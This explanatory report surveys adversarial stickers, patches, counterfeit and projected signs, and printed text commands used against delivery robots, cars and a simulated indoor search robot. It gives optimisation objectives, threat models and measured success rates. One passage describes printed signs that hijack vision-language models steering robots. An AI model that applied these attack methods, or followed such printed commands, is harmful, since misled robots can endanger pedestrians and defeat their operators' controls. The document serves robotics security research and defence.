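# Adversarial images and spoofed signs against robots that move among people

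## How a robot among people sees, and how its sight can be misled

A mobile social robot moves by itself among people and has to interact with them and respect their social norms. Examples include small delivery robots on city pavements and errand robots in hospital corridors. They navigate partly with perception models, which are learned models that turn camera images into labels, positions, distances or descriptions. Someone can deliberately alter an input so that the model gives a wrong output, though a person would still read the input correctly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs so that it learns to answer them correctly. Much of the experimental work used photographs, cars, drones or indoor agents, so its results need some care when applied to a slow robot on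 a pavement.

### Robots in public space

In *A Systematic Review on Social Robots in Public Spaces*, Oruma, Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues (2022) start from five properties that an earlier survey had drawn from 143 publications and online definitions. A social robot has a body, acts autonomously, senses its surroundings and responds to them in a human way, interacts with people and other robots, and follows social norms. They also expect it to interact emotionally, which delivery robots hardly do. In a second review, *Security Aspects of Social Robots in Public Spaces*, Oruma, Ayele and colleagues (2023) define social robots more loosely, as autonomous, embodied agents that interact and communicate according to social behaviours and predefined rules. Delivery robots fit this definition. Jacobs, in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, reports that the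 robots of Serve Robotics, a large American operator, slow down near pedestrians and turn slightly before they move off, to signal their direction.

In the 2022 review, public space means any place open to everyone, indoors or outdoors, regardless of who owns it or what hours it keeps. This includes shopping malls, museums and hospitals.

Anyone can walk up to a robot in such a place, including people who want to harm it. The 2022 review argues that this closeness, together with "little or no supervision", raises the chance that an attack succeeds. A car or a drone is soon gone, but a slow or stationary robot gives people time to study it and to try what the reviewers call non-invasive attacks, such as spoofing or blinding its sensors. The second review adds that existing safety standards, written for industrial robots, need revision before they suit public space.

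Robots' speeds vary, and remote supervision has limits. Starship Technologies, in *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*, gives a speed of about 4 mph and a weight of about 80 lb without cargo, but Serve's third-generation robots reach 11 mph, a running pace, according to Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025. Remote staff at Serve watch the fleet over video and help at crossings, and Starship claims that a remote assistant constantly monitors its robots. A remote supervisor can stop a robot that heads for the kerb but cannot prevent a passer-by from fixing something to a lamp post. A person who sees an adversarial example over video will also, by definition, read it in the ordinary way.

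### From a camera frame to the wheels

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement and its front camera takes a picture of a shopfront, a lamp post and a woman walking towards the robot with a pushchair. In the classic design, that picture passes through a chain of separate programs.

The software first runs a detector, which draws a box around each object in the picture and gives the box a label and a confidence score. It then drops boxes with low scores, so a person in a dropped box is missing from all later processing. Starship explained in Robotics & Automation News (2018) that radars, cameras and ultrasonic sensors may show that something is 10 metres away, but the robot must also identify its category, because pedestrians, bicycles and animals call for different reactions.

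Next the robot needs distances. It can measure them with lidar (laser pulses), radar or other time-of-flight sensors, compute them from two cameras, or use a learned model to estimate them from a single picture. The choice matters for security because ink on a poster has little effect on a pulse's travel time, while a learned estimate depends on how the scene looks.

A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, matching the woman in this picture to the woman detected a fifth of a second ago, and works out her velocity. Another model uses her recent positions to forecast where she will walk over the next few seconds, a step called trajectory prediction. *SidewalkBench* (2026), a benchmark for navigation on urban pavements, treats this step as essential because pedestrians move in complex ways and a robot has to predict their intent. A planner compares possible paths against the forecasts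 and picks one, and a controller converts the path into wheel speeds.

Small errors can grow along this chain. If the detector wrongly moves the woman's position 20 cm sideways between two frames taken 0.2 seconds apart, her sideways speed before smoothing comes out as 1 metre per second, and a three-second forecast puts her 3 metres from where she will be. Trackers smooth their estimates to damp such jumps, but this protects much less against a persistent error than against a single bad frame.

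The motor command also moves the camera, so the next picture differs from the last. A sticker that fooled the detector from 6 metres may fail from 5, or the robot's first swerve may put the sticker where it fools the detector more effectively. Only a closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs move the robot and so change what it sees next, can show which happens.

### When a language model chooses the manoeuvre

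A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, and some newer robots use one to make high-level decisions. *WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at ETH Zurich on a robot with wheeled legs. The robot receives walking directions from an ordinary web map. Every 2 seconds, a vision-language model on a remote server takes in the directions, a satellite image and the camera pictures from the last 15 metres, and issues one short command, such as to cross the road to the left. A second model, on board, draws a path for that command as ten points in the camera image. A third program, trained by reinforcement learning, uses depth images to steer the robot along the path, five times a second.

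In simulation, the system completed 83% of long missions with perfect satellite positioning and 63% with a drifting error of 7 metres. In the real world, it covered up to 1.37 km at about 1.1 metres per second, and an operator intervened briefly twice on the longest run.

WayTrace has no separate stage that labels pedestrians and predicts where they will walk. Patel and colleagues concede that the path it draws can run close to a pole or through a parked bicycle, and they leave such obstacles to the depth-based program. A misleading picture would therefore do its damage in the choice of manoeuvre rather than in obstacle avoidance. That is still serious for a pavement robot, because its riskiest manoeuvre is crossing a road.

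Other research goes further towards a single model. A vision-language-action model takes images and a spoken or written task and outputs robot movements directly. *SidewalkBench* also points to recent navigation models that need only one colour camera, which leaves no second sensor to check the camera against.

Public descriptions of the robots now in use, though limited, fit the older chain. Jacobs says that delivery robots in general use cameras and lidar to map the terrain, software trained on street images to interpret it, and a planning engine to adjust the path. That is too broad. Starship lists twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensing for its robots, while Vision Systems Design's *Mobile Robots Use Machine Vision to Deliver Food* describes another company's robots, which use lidar to locate themselves and build a 3D map.

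Coco Robotics, a third operator, used to have people drive its robots remotely at every step. According to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, almost every company has since moved to autonomous driving, with human supervisors as backup. Coco has also donated data and equipment to the academic project behind *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), but that does not show what software its own robots run.

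Indoors, the Moxi robot carries medicines and samples through hospitals, takes lifts and opens doors with a badge. S&P Global (2026) counts Moxi robots in more than 25 US hospital facilities. Serve, which bought Moxi's maker in January 2026, says they navigate using "onboard sensors and AI" but does not describe the system's design. WayTrace is a research robot, and these accounts do not establish whether a vision-language model chooses the movements of any commercial fleet.

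### What an adversarial example is, exactly

A picture reaches a model as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Write x for the original list, f for the model and ε for the perturbation budget, which is the largest change to each input value that an attacker is assumed to make. An altered list x′ is an adversarial example if

- |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i, and
- f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f(x) was correct.

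The budget replaces the definition's requirement that a person still read x′ correctly, since a person would do so if ε is small enough. If the model outputs a distance or a position, the second condition is instead that its error exceeds a stated tolerance.

A model with only three inputs shows the mechanism. It multiplies the inputs by the weights (2, −1, 1), adds the results to get a score, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. The inputs are (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the attacker may change each by 0.15. The attacker reduces the score by lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one.

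| Weight | Original value | Contribution | Altered value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | | **−0.1** |

The score falls by 0.6, so the system no longer detects the pedestrian. (Inputs can be negative because software often centres pixel values on zero.) In general, the largest drop is ε multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. Any ε above 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125 would have been enough.

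With three inputs, 0.15 is a large change, half of the first value. Pictures have far more inputs. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one grey level out of 256 is a step of about 0.004, which nobody would notice. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, moving one pixel by that step shifts the score by only 0.0002 on average, but moving all 10,000, each in the harmful direction, shifts it by 2, four times the score of 0.5 in the small example.

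Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because about half of its changes push the score up and half push it down. If the weights are of equal size, the typical remainder grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Here it is 0.0002 × 100 = 0.02, a hundredth of the attack's effect. So a model may work well despite grain, dust and drizzle and still fail when someone chooses the direction of every change.

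Real perception models are not linear, but many behave roughly linearly for small changes to any given picture. The gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, then takes the place of the weights.

Someone on the pavement cannot edit the robot's pixels but can make a physical adversarial example, a real object such as a sticker or poster that must work through a camera, from changing angles and in changing light. It is often an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region of the scene and optimised to mislead a model. A patch is limited in area but hardly limited in how much it can change each pixel, so its total effect on the score can be the same. If it covers 100 of the 10,000 pixels and changes each by 0.4, the score again moves by 2. People will see the patch, though they may take it for graffiti or an advertisement.

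### Altered images, counterfeit signs and printed commands

Adversarial examples are only one way to deceive a robot through its camera. Discussions of "fake signs" tend to conflate three things that need different remedies.

An altered image makes the perception model misread the scene. For example, any passer-by can still recognize an altered stop sign, but the model outputs something else. The fault is in the model, and better training may fix it.

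A counterfeit sign is a sign or projected image that the model reads correctly but that has no authority or does not belong there. For example, a prankster might set a convincing "pavement closed" board across an open pavement, and the perception model would label it correctly. More accurate perception would not help, and might even make the robot respond to the board more reliably. The robot lacks a way to check whether the board belongs there.

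A printed command is text in the scene that a vision-language model treats as an instruction. *Simple printed signs can hijack self-driving cars and robots*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes tests of such commands by researchers in Santa Cruz and at Johns Hopkins. An ordinary detector can label a poster as a poster, but it cannot interpret the text on it as an instruction. The danger arises in newer designs, where text from the street enters the same model that issues the robot's commands.

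The last two sometimes overlap. A board that tells all robots to turn back is a counterfeit sign to a robot programmed with a rule about such boards, but a printed command to a robot whose language model just follows the text.

Oruma and colleagues propose three countermeasures in their scenario of robot abuse: spare sensors, adversarial examples to harden the AI model, and validation of the robot's route. Hardening addresses altered images. Only route validation could catch a counterfeit sign, because a detour that no map or operator can confirm is suspicious even if the robot has read the sign correctly.

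### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers write down their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, it is unclear which attacks a "robust" robot can withstand.

An attacker may want to misdirect the robot. In the 2022 review's scenario, people place obstacles or spoofed signs on its route to send it to an isolated spot, where others can cover its cameras, vandalise it or steal it. An attacker who only wants to stop the robot has more direct methods than visual trickery. A Starship robot comes to a complete halt when an object or person is in front of it. In *Crowbar attacks, kid mischief, dog pee* (2022), the Los Angeles Times described a queue of Starship robots on a university campus, stuck behind discarded scooters. Students who tried to clear the way kept the robots waiting by walking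 back and forth in front of them.

Causing a collision is the attacker's hardest aim. The attacker has to hide an obstacle or a person from the cameras, and the attack still fails if radar or lidar detects what the cameras missed, or if an emergency brake stops the robot in time. A collision is much easier to cause when the robot relies on one camera.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internal parameters. In the small example, the attacker had to know which weights were positive and which were negative. With a real network, white-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without the parameters, either by trying inputs and watching the outputs or by preparing the attack on a similar model and hoping that it transfers to the target.

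Proprietary software protects commercial fleets less than it seems to where developers build on public models, because outsiders may not be limited to black-box attacks. Patel and colleagues use an off-the-shelf vision-language model and intend to release their own models and code. This is good scientific practice, but it would also show an attacker much of how the system works. An attacker using a counterfeit sign needs no access to the model, only a fair guess at which signs the robot responds to.

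The last item is the attacker's capability. An attacker who can change the digital image has far more power than one who can only put objects in the street, so results that assume the first kind of attacker are weak evidence about the second.

### Incidents up to late 2026

No deliberate visual attack on a deployed public-space robot appears to be on public record up to late November 2026. The closest thing to a claim is in the 2022 review, which lists fake images and signs in a robot's path among examples of "reported" abuse. However, the review labels the surrounding scenario hypothetical, and the four studies it cites as support are, judging by their titles, about children's abuse of robots, bullying and the privacy of telepresence robots, not spoofed signs. The same review found 14 studies that reported cyberattacks of some kind, only one of which involved an attack on the AI. It also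 cites an earlier survey, which concluded that most people working in social robotics had yet to observe a cyberattack.

People interfere with robots in cruder ways, none of which requires the cameras to fail. The Los Angeles Times article cited above describes kicks and barricades set up as pranks. Popular Science's *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* reports that after delivery robots arrived in the city in March 2026, somebody kicked one over at around midnight, and somebody sat on another and covered it in graffiti. Philadelphia police also arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for standing in front of an Avride robot to protest lost delivery jobs, as the Romanian outlet Mediafax reported in *Pensionară de 78 de ani, încătușată deoarece a blocat un robot*. Passers-by bent or snapped the flag poles on Avride's robots so often that the company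 redesigned them, according to Business Insider Japan's *AI配送ロボットの普及を阻むのは、歩行者のいたずらや信号機？*. A podcast episode of 9 November 2026, *Delivery robots are under attack*, also covers kicks and blockades.

Robots also go wrong with no apparent attacker. In March 2026 a Serve robot and a Coco robot each smashed into a Chicago bus shelter, within days of each other. Coco called its crash the first with such a structure in more than a million miles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Video of the Serve robot shows it almost halfway past the shelter before it veers into the glass. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* notes that neither company had explained the cause, and that Coco had announced a new system for locating its robots by camera less than two weeks earlier. Some people online suspected a link, but nobody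 has established one. In Arizona a delivery robot stopped in the middle of an armed police operation and stayed until it ended. Its owners maintained that it had behaved as planned, according to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*.

The lack of recorded attacks using altered signs or images is weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because they would be hard to notice. Kicking a robot leaves dents, and blocking its path draws a crowd with phones. A robot misled by an altered sign would look much like the one in Chicago, turning the wrong way for no reason a bystander could see. Only the operator's logs could show how its perception model had interpreted the scene.

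## Altered stop signs, and what happened when commercial systems were tested

No attack on a deployed robot has been recorded, so the evidence comes from experiments. Many of the early ones used road signs, which stand unguarded in public and have meanings everyone knows. A pavement robot has little use for a stop sign, but the experiments show what conditions an altered object must withstand to mislead a moving camera.

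### The stickers

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether adversarial examples could work in the physical world. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues had shown the first physical attack in 2016, and Lu and colleagues soon responded that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then tried a physical attack on a stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017).

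The researchers assumed an attacker who could alter objects beside the road but not the vehicle, and who had full knowledge of the sign classifier (a white-box attack). They defended the assumption of full knowledge by arguing that someone could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model.

The team could not use an invisible change, because a camera may not register differences that small, a printer reproduces only some colours, and nobody can control the background behind a sign, which shifts as the viewer moves. They settled for a change that people would see but ignore. They confined it with a mask, which is a grid the size of the image with ones where a sticker would go and zeros elsewhere. They shaped the mask to look like graffiti.

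Within the mask, a program searched for the colouring δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*).

Here M is the mask and f the classifier. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. P penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, each xᵢ is a picture of the stop sign. Some were photographs taken at various distances, at various angles and in various light, and others were copies that software had cropped, brightened or distorted. Tᵢ turns and scales the sticker to match the sign in that picture. J measures how far the classifier's output is from y*, the label that the attacker wants. The search therefore looks for a single sticker that works well on average across all the pictures.

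The team built both of the classifiers they attacked. One distinguished 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. The other used a German collection of signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and reached 95.7%. For the laboratory tests, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone camera to a car, approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The attacker wanted the American classifier to read the stop sign as a speed limit of 45, and the German one to read it as a speed limit of 80. The percentages below are attack success rates.

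| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The laboratory distances are more relevant to a slow robot, and some of the stickers did worse close up. The graffiti stickers failed at five of the 15 positions, four of them at 5 feet. The abstract stickers worked at every position against the American classifier, but sometimes only narrowly. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. Software that drops low-scoring labels would probably have discarded the speed limit label, but the robot would still not have recognized the stop sign.

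Eykholt and colleagues also tested stickers on two indoor objects, which an errand robot is more likely to come across. A general-purpose image classifier mistook a microwave with a single sticker on it for a phone in 90% of the test pictures, and a stickered coffee mug for a cash machine in 71.4%.

### Why the print survives the camera

Suppose a stop sign scores 0.5 from nearby, from far away and from the side, and the label changes once the score falls below zero. Pattern A lowers the score by 0.8 from nearby, by 0.1 from far away and not at all from the side. Pattern B lowers it by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.55, which changes the label in all three views. An attacker who uses only the nearby picture picks A, but the correct label returns when the camera moves far away or to the side. A search that averages over the three views picks B, because B lowers the score by about 0.62 on average and A by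 only 0.3.

Patterns like A tend to depend on fine detail, which blurs when the sign appears small in the image. Larger blotches keep their contrast when the camera tilts or the light fades. This is why physical adversarial examples are usually coarse and easy to see, while digital ones can be invisible.

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, measured the effect of averaging on 1,000 images of traffic signs. Without averaging, a standard digital attack succeeded on 96.38% of the images, but 89.75% of those successes stopped working after random changes of perspective, brightness and size. With averaging, the attack succeeded on 99.07%, and only 3.6% of those successes stopped working. Overall, roughly 10% of the attacks without averaging survived the changes, compared with 95% of those with it.

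The average only covers conditions that the attacker thought of. A delivery robot looks up at a pole-mounted sign from about knee height, and someone preparing stickers for cars would have no reason to include that angle. This gives the robot some accidental protection against those stickers, but an attacker targeting the robot can remove it by adding low viewpoints to the collection.

### Logos that a classifier labels as signs

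Sitawarin's team also altered company logos so that a classifier labelled them as traffic signs. The classifier had to assign one of 43 road-sign labels to every picture, even a logo. Normally this does little harm, because the confidence is low and the label changes from frame to frame, so the software can discard the result. One unaltered logo was classified as "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59. After alteration, it was classified as "stop" with a confidence of 1.0, and altered logos kept their false labels across many simulated views. The filter fails because the alteration produces the high confidence and stable label that the software uses to recognise real signs.

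Sitawarin and colleagues printed posters 30 inches across, fixed them to a pole and drove towards them at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 95.74% of frames for altered traffic signs, 95.24% for custom signs and 56.60% for logos. The custom signs were made by filling a drawing or some text on a plain disc with adversarial colours. The team summarise the rate for their innocuous-looking signs as over 95%, which is true of the custom signs but not the logos. The rates cover only frames in which an earlier stage had found a circular object, and they come from two samples of each kind.

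*DARTS*, a longer paper by the same team (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), tested 140 altered logos as digital files. It reports a success rate of 85.71%, which fell to 65.07% under simulated changes of view. The team also found that the logos did better than altered traffic signs against classifiers hardened by adversarial training. That training used altered traffic signs, so it taught the classifiers nothing about logos.

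Logos matter more than stop signs for a robot on a shopping street, because it passes logos at close range all day. The risk depends on whether the robot's model must label every object as some kind of sign or can also label it as not a sign. A model with the second option can label a logo correctly, though an attacker can still try to make it choose a sign instead.

### The objection about detectors

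Both teams had attacked small classifiers, and Eykholt's team had also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. When Eykholt's team cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the share of pictures given the attacker's label fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one. A vehicle has no hand-cropped pictures, so it generally runs a detector, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene.

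Lu and colleagues tested the stickers on detectors and stated the result in their title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), repeated the objection and added that autonomous vehicles use detectors more often than classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues had said that detectors were outside the scope of their paper.

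The word "currently" was wise, because Eykholt's group soon extended its method to YOLO, a widely used detector, and other teams developed their own attacks. The broader objection still applied, since a commercial product combines its detector with other software that outsiders cannot inspect. An attack that works on a published detector may not work on the product, so the attacks had to be tested on a car.

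### A production car in 2019

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested adversarial signs on a real car at a test track in the Negev desert. They worked in the automotive security unit of Harman International and chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems then recognised no others. The attack was black-box, so they prepared the signs using their own classifier.

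The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their candidate signs to transfer, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from many angles and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 fooled that classifier from more than 90% of the angles at which it had labelled the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers chose by hand which of those to print.

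About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap, at speeds between 30 and 70 km/h. The figure applies to a small set of preselected signs, not to adversarial signs in general. The team's successes include an unplanned effect in which the sign reader froze for about a minute. The team counted a sign as a failure when the car did not react to it, though a car that misses a speed limit has also been deceived in a sense.

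The attack worked on this car despite the objection about small classifiers. But only one car was tested, and the attackers could read its internal data network to see which sign it had recognised. A passer-by experimenting on a delivery robot sees only whether it stops or turns.

### Four cars on a rooftop

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They tested only attacks meant to hide signs from the cars. They counted an attack as a failure if the car still displayed the stop sign or the 25 mph limit when the driver needed it.

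The team rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt's group, and prepared each using two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one car did both), which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun.

The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. One of the two used the Eykholt method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in the earlier work. An attack that had reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car in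 2022 failed against all four cars.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is generous, since it counts every car sold by five brands when they tested only one model from each of four of them. Whether an attack works seems to depend on the product and even on the particular sign, and nobody could have told from the outside which of the four cars was the weak one.

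The way the two studies of real cars chose their designs helps explain the gap between 40% and 6.67%. Wang's team took a dozen ready-made designs, while Morgulis and colleagues started with 1,500 and discarded nearly all of them. A prankster with a downloaded pattern is in roughly the same position as Wang's team and will probably fail. Someone who has a copy of the target, or long access to one, can keep searching for a design that works. The cars in the rooftop test moved at close to a delivery robot's speed, so the test is a better guide than most to how robots on the pavement would respond, though the cars' software differs from a robot's.

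### What a memory of signs changes

Wang's team suspected that the way the cars store recognised signs was part of the explanation. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past its location. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars had stored the sign's type and position until they passed the spot. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds.

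With such a memory, a sticker that hides a sign has to work during the entire approach, because a single lapse lets the car register the sign and keep it. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Divide the approach into m windows, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and let p be the chance that the attack works in any one window. Then

- hiding a real sign succeeds with probability pᵐ, and
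- making a false sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If p is 0.5 and there are five windows, the two attacks have success chances of 3% and 97%. An older measure that averages over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks on this basis. The Eykholt method, adapted to hide a stop sign from a detector that the attacker knows completely, worked in 56.8% of frames on average, but its success rate for the whole approach was only 6.6%. The rate fell because the attack, though nearly perfect beyond 20 metres, worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. For one attack that makes a false stop sign appear, the recalculated rate was 64.2% even on models unfamiliar to the attacker.

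Both effects would be stronger for a slow robot. If a sign is visible from 30 metres, a car at 25 mph gets about three one-second windows and a robot at 4 mph gets about 17. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each window has a 73% chance of succeeding against the car and a 17% chance against the robot. A false sign that registers in only 10% of windows has a 27% chance of fooling the car and an 83% chance of fooling the robot. This assumes that the robot stores signs as the cars do, which its designer may not have chosen.

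The formulas also assume the windows are independent, but they are not. The same sticker in the same light tends to keep working or keep failing, as in the rooftop runs, which had either three successes out of three or none. When the windows are strongly correlated, both probabilities move back towards p and the gap between them shrinks.

Memory does not fully explain the rooftop results either. The one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that failed was one of the three that had it. Memory makes hiding a sign harder in principle, but something else must have protected the car without it, and Wang and colleagues could not inspect that car's system to find out what.

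### Projected phantoms

An attacker may not need an adversarial pattern if a false sign has to register only once. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) used a drone-mounted projector to show a traffic sign to Mobileye, an add-on camera system that warns drivers. The system interpreted the projection as a real sign.

The same group, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, went on to test a Tesla in *Phantom of the ADAS*, a 2020 conference paper on advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). They call such images phantoms, meaning pictures without depth that a system treats as real objects. They inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. It also braked for a picture of a pedestrian they projected onto the road. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*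 (2020) reports that it took 420 milliseconds to fool the Tesla reliably and 125 milliseconds to fool the Mobileye, so the shortest dependable exposure for the Tesla is uncertain, though both durations are brief enough for a person to miss the image.

These are counterfeit signs, because the model correctly labelled a stop sign that had no authority over traffic. As with the prankster's "pavement closed" board, a better classifier would not help, and here it might detect fainter and briefer phantoms that the present one misses. Adversarial training would not help either, because the label is already right. Nassi and colleagues similarly say that phantoms are not a bug that a programmer can patch, because nobody trained the models to tell real objects from fake ones.

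They suspect that Tesla's software follows a "better safe than sorry" rule, braking for anything the camera detects even when radar and ultrasonic sensors find nothing there. This is defensible for a projected pedestrian, because a car that ignored the camera to avoid a needless stop could kill a real person whom the radar missed. The rule is less risky for a delivery robot than for a car, because stopping abruptly at walking pace does little harm. However, it also lets anyone with a projector hold up the robot.

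Their proposed check, GhostBusters, leaves the detector unchanged and needs only the existing camera. It adds four small neural networks that each examine one aspect of a detected object: its light, its surface, its depth or its context, meaning whether such an object belongs in that place. A final step combines their outputs. In the team's tests, the check caught 99.4% of phantoms and rejected no real objects.

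The check works very well against projections but would be much weaker against a solid counterfeit. A real metal sign moved to the wrong street reflects light properly and has the right surface and depth. Only the context network could flag it, and a prankster who chooses a plausible spot can fool that network too. Phantom signs can also be printed. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes road signs embedded in printed advertisements so discreetly that drivers and printing-house staff do not notice them, but a driver-assistance camera does.

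### Signals on the pavement

Every sign in these experiments was meant for drivers. A pavement robot can ignore nearly all of them, since a speed limit does not affect a machine moving at walking pace. The robot depends on crossing lights, temporary boards that close a path and, indoors, things such as lift displays and barriers around a wet floor. None of the experiments described here used a pedestrian signal, so their results apply to one only by inference.

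The crossing light is the serious case because a false green figure may send the robot into traffic, while a false red one only delays it. Sign memory, which made hiding attacks so hard on the rooftop, gives no protection here. A car can remember a stop sign, but a robot must not remember a green light, because the signal is valid only while it is lit. An attack therefore has to work only at the moment the robot decides to cross.

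The phantom check would also be less effective for crossing lights. A real crossing light is a flat, glowing figure, so its light, surface and depth would distinguish it from a projection less clearly than they do a painted metal sign. The check would have to rely mostly on context. A robot could compare the light's position with a map of signals, which would expose a green figure shining from a shop window but not a real signal that somebody had altered.

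How much these attacks matter depends on what else the robot checks before it leaves the kerb. A remote supervisor watching the junction over video may notice that the traffic has not stopped. Radar can detect an approaching car whatever colour the light appears to be. A robot that looks for cars after detecting the green figure is much harder to harm than one that crosses straight away.

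## Patterned objects and false labels against a robot searching a building

A car passes a stop sign once, in a few seconds, but a robot searching a building may spend minutes among the same furniture and see one object from dozens of positions. As with the cars that remembered signs, this should make an object harder to hide, because one clear view is enough to detect it. But a searching robot also builds a map, and it may act on a mistake long after making it. In two experiments in simulated homes, one team hid the object that the robot was looking for, and the other gave the robot a false one to find.

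### Hiding a television

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, used a standard task called object-goal navigation. The robot starts at a random spot in a home it has no map of, receives the name of a type of object, such as a chair, and has to find one. The researchers recorded how often it succeeded and how far from the object it ended up. They also used a score that penalises detours, called success weighted by path length. It is the average over all runs of

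S × l / max(p, l),

where S is 1 if the robot finds the object and 0 if it does not, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that travels 20 metres to reach a television 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that run.

In this threat model, the attacker can attach things to objects in the home but cannot touch the robot or its software. The white-box attack targets the robot's detector, Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that outlines and labels the objects in each camera image.

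As with the stop-sign stickers, a program searches for the patch that causes the largest average error over many viewpoints. It uses a renderer instead of stretching flat photographs. The renderer draws the whole room in three dimensions as a camera at each viewpoint would see it. The program places virtual cameras in circles around the object at several distances, then discards any from which the detector misses the object even without a patch.

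Each pixel of the patch has an opacity as well as a colour, so the object can show through. Chen and colleagues optimised the colours first and the opacity afterwards, because they expected that optimising both at once might lock a strong texture into a conspicuous opacity early on. Both stages optimise only for the detector's failure, so the patch's natural look comes mainly from making it partly transparent at the start.

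On a television, the detector failed in 19% of the test views with no patch and in 30% with a random pattern. A patch optimised from a single view raised the failures to 74%, one optimised from 20 views raised them to 89%, and tuning the opacity raised them to 98%. Covering part of the screen therefore explains little of the optimised patches' effect. The team describe 100 test views that were not used to design the patch, but the percentages match fractions of 121, so they may include the 20 views that were.

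The team then let the robot search for six types of object.

| Object | Success, no patch | Success, patch | Path-weighted score, no patch | Path-weighted score, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100% | 60% | 63.03 | 14.81 |
| Plant | 93.75% | 62.5% | 26.60 | 7.98 |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 55.83 | 46.44 |
| Chair | 100% | 83.33% | 65.18 | 47.12 |
| Sofa | 100% | 78.57% | 57.28 | 42.19 |
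| Toilet | 81.25% | 56.25% | 43.32 | 27.42 |
| **Average** | **94.85%** | **72.46%** | **51.87** | **30.99** |

On average, the patch lowered the robot's success rate by 22.39 percentage points. An older attack that repaints the whole object lowered it by 10.41 points, though it worked better than the patch against the plant. The robot found the bed just as often with the patch as without, perhaps because a bed is large and a patch covers little of it. The differences between objects may not mean much, since each object appeared in only one home. The number of runs is also unclear. The paper seems to give 100 for each object, but rates such as 93.75% and 78.57% cannot come from 100 runs, and instead fit 16 and 14.

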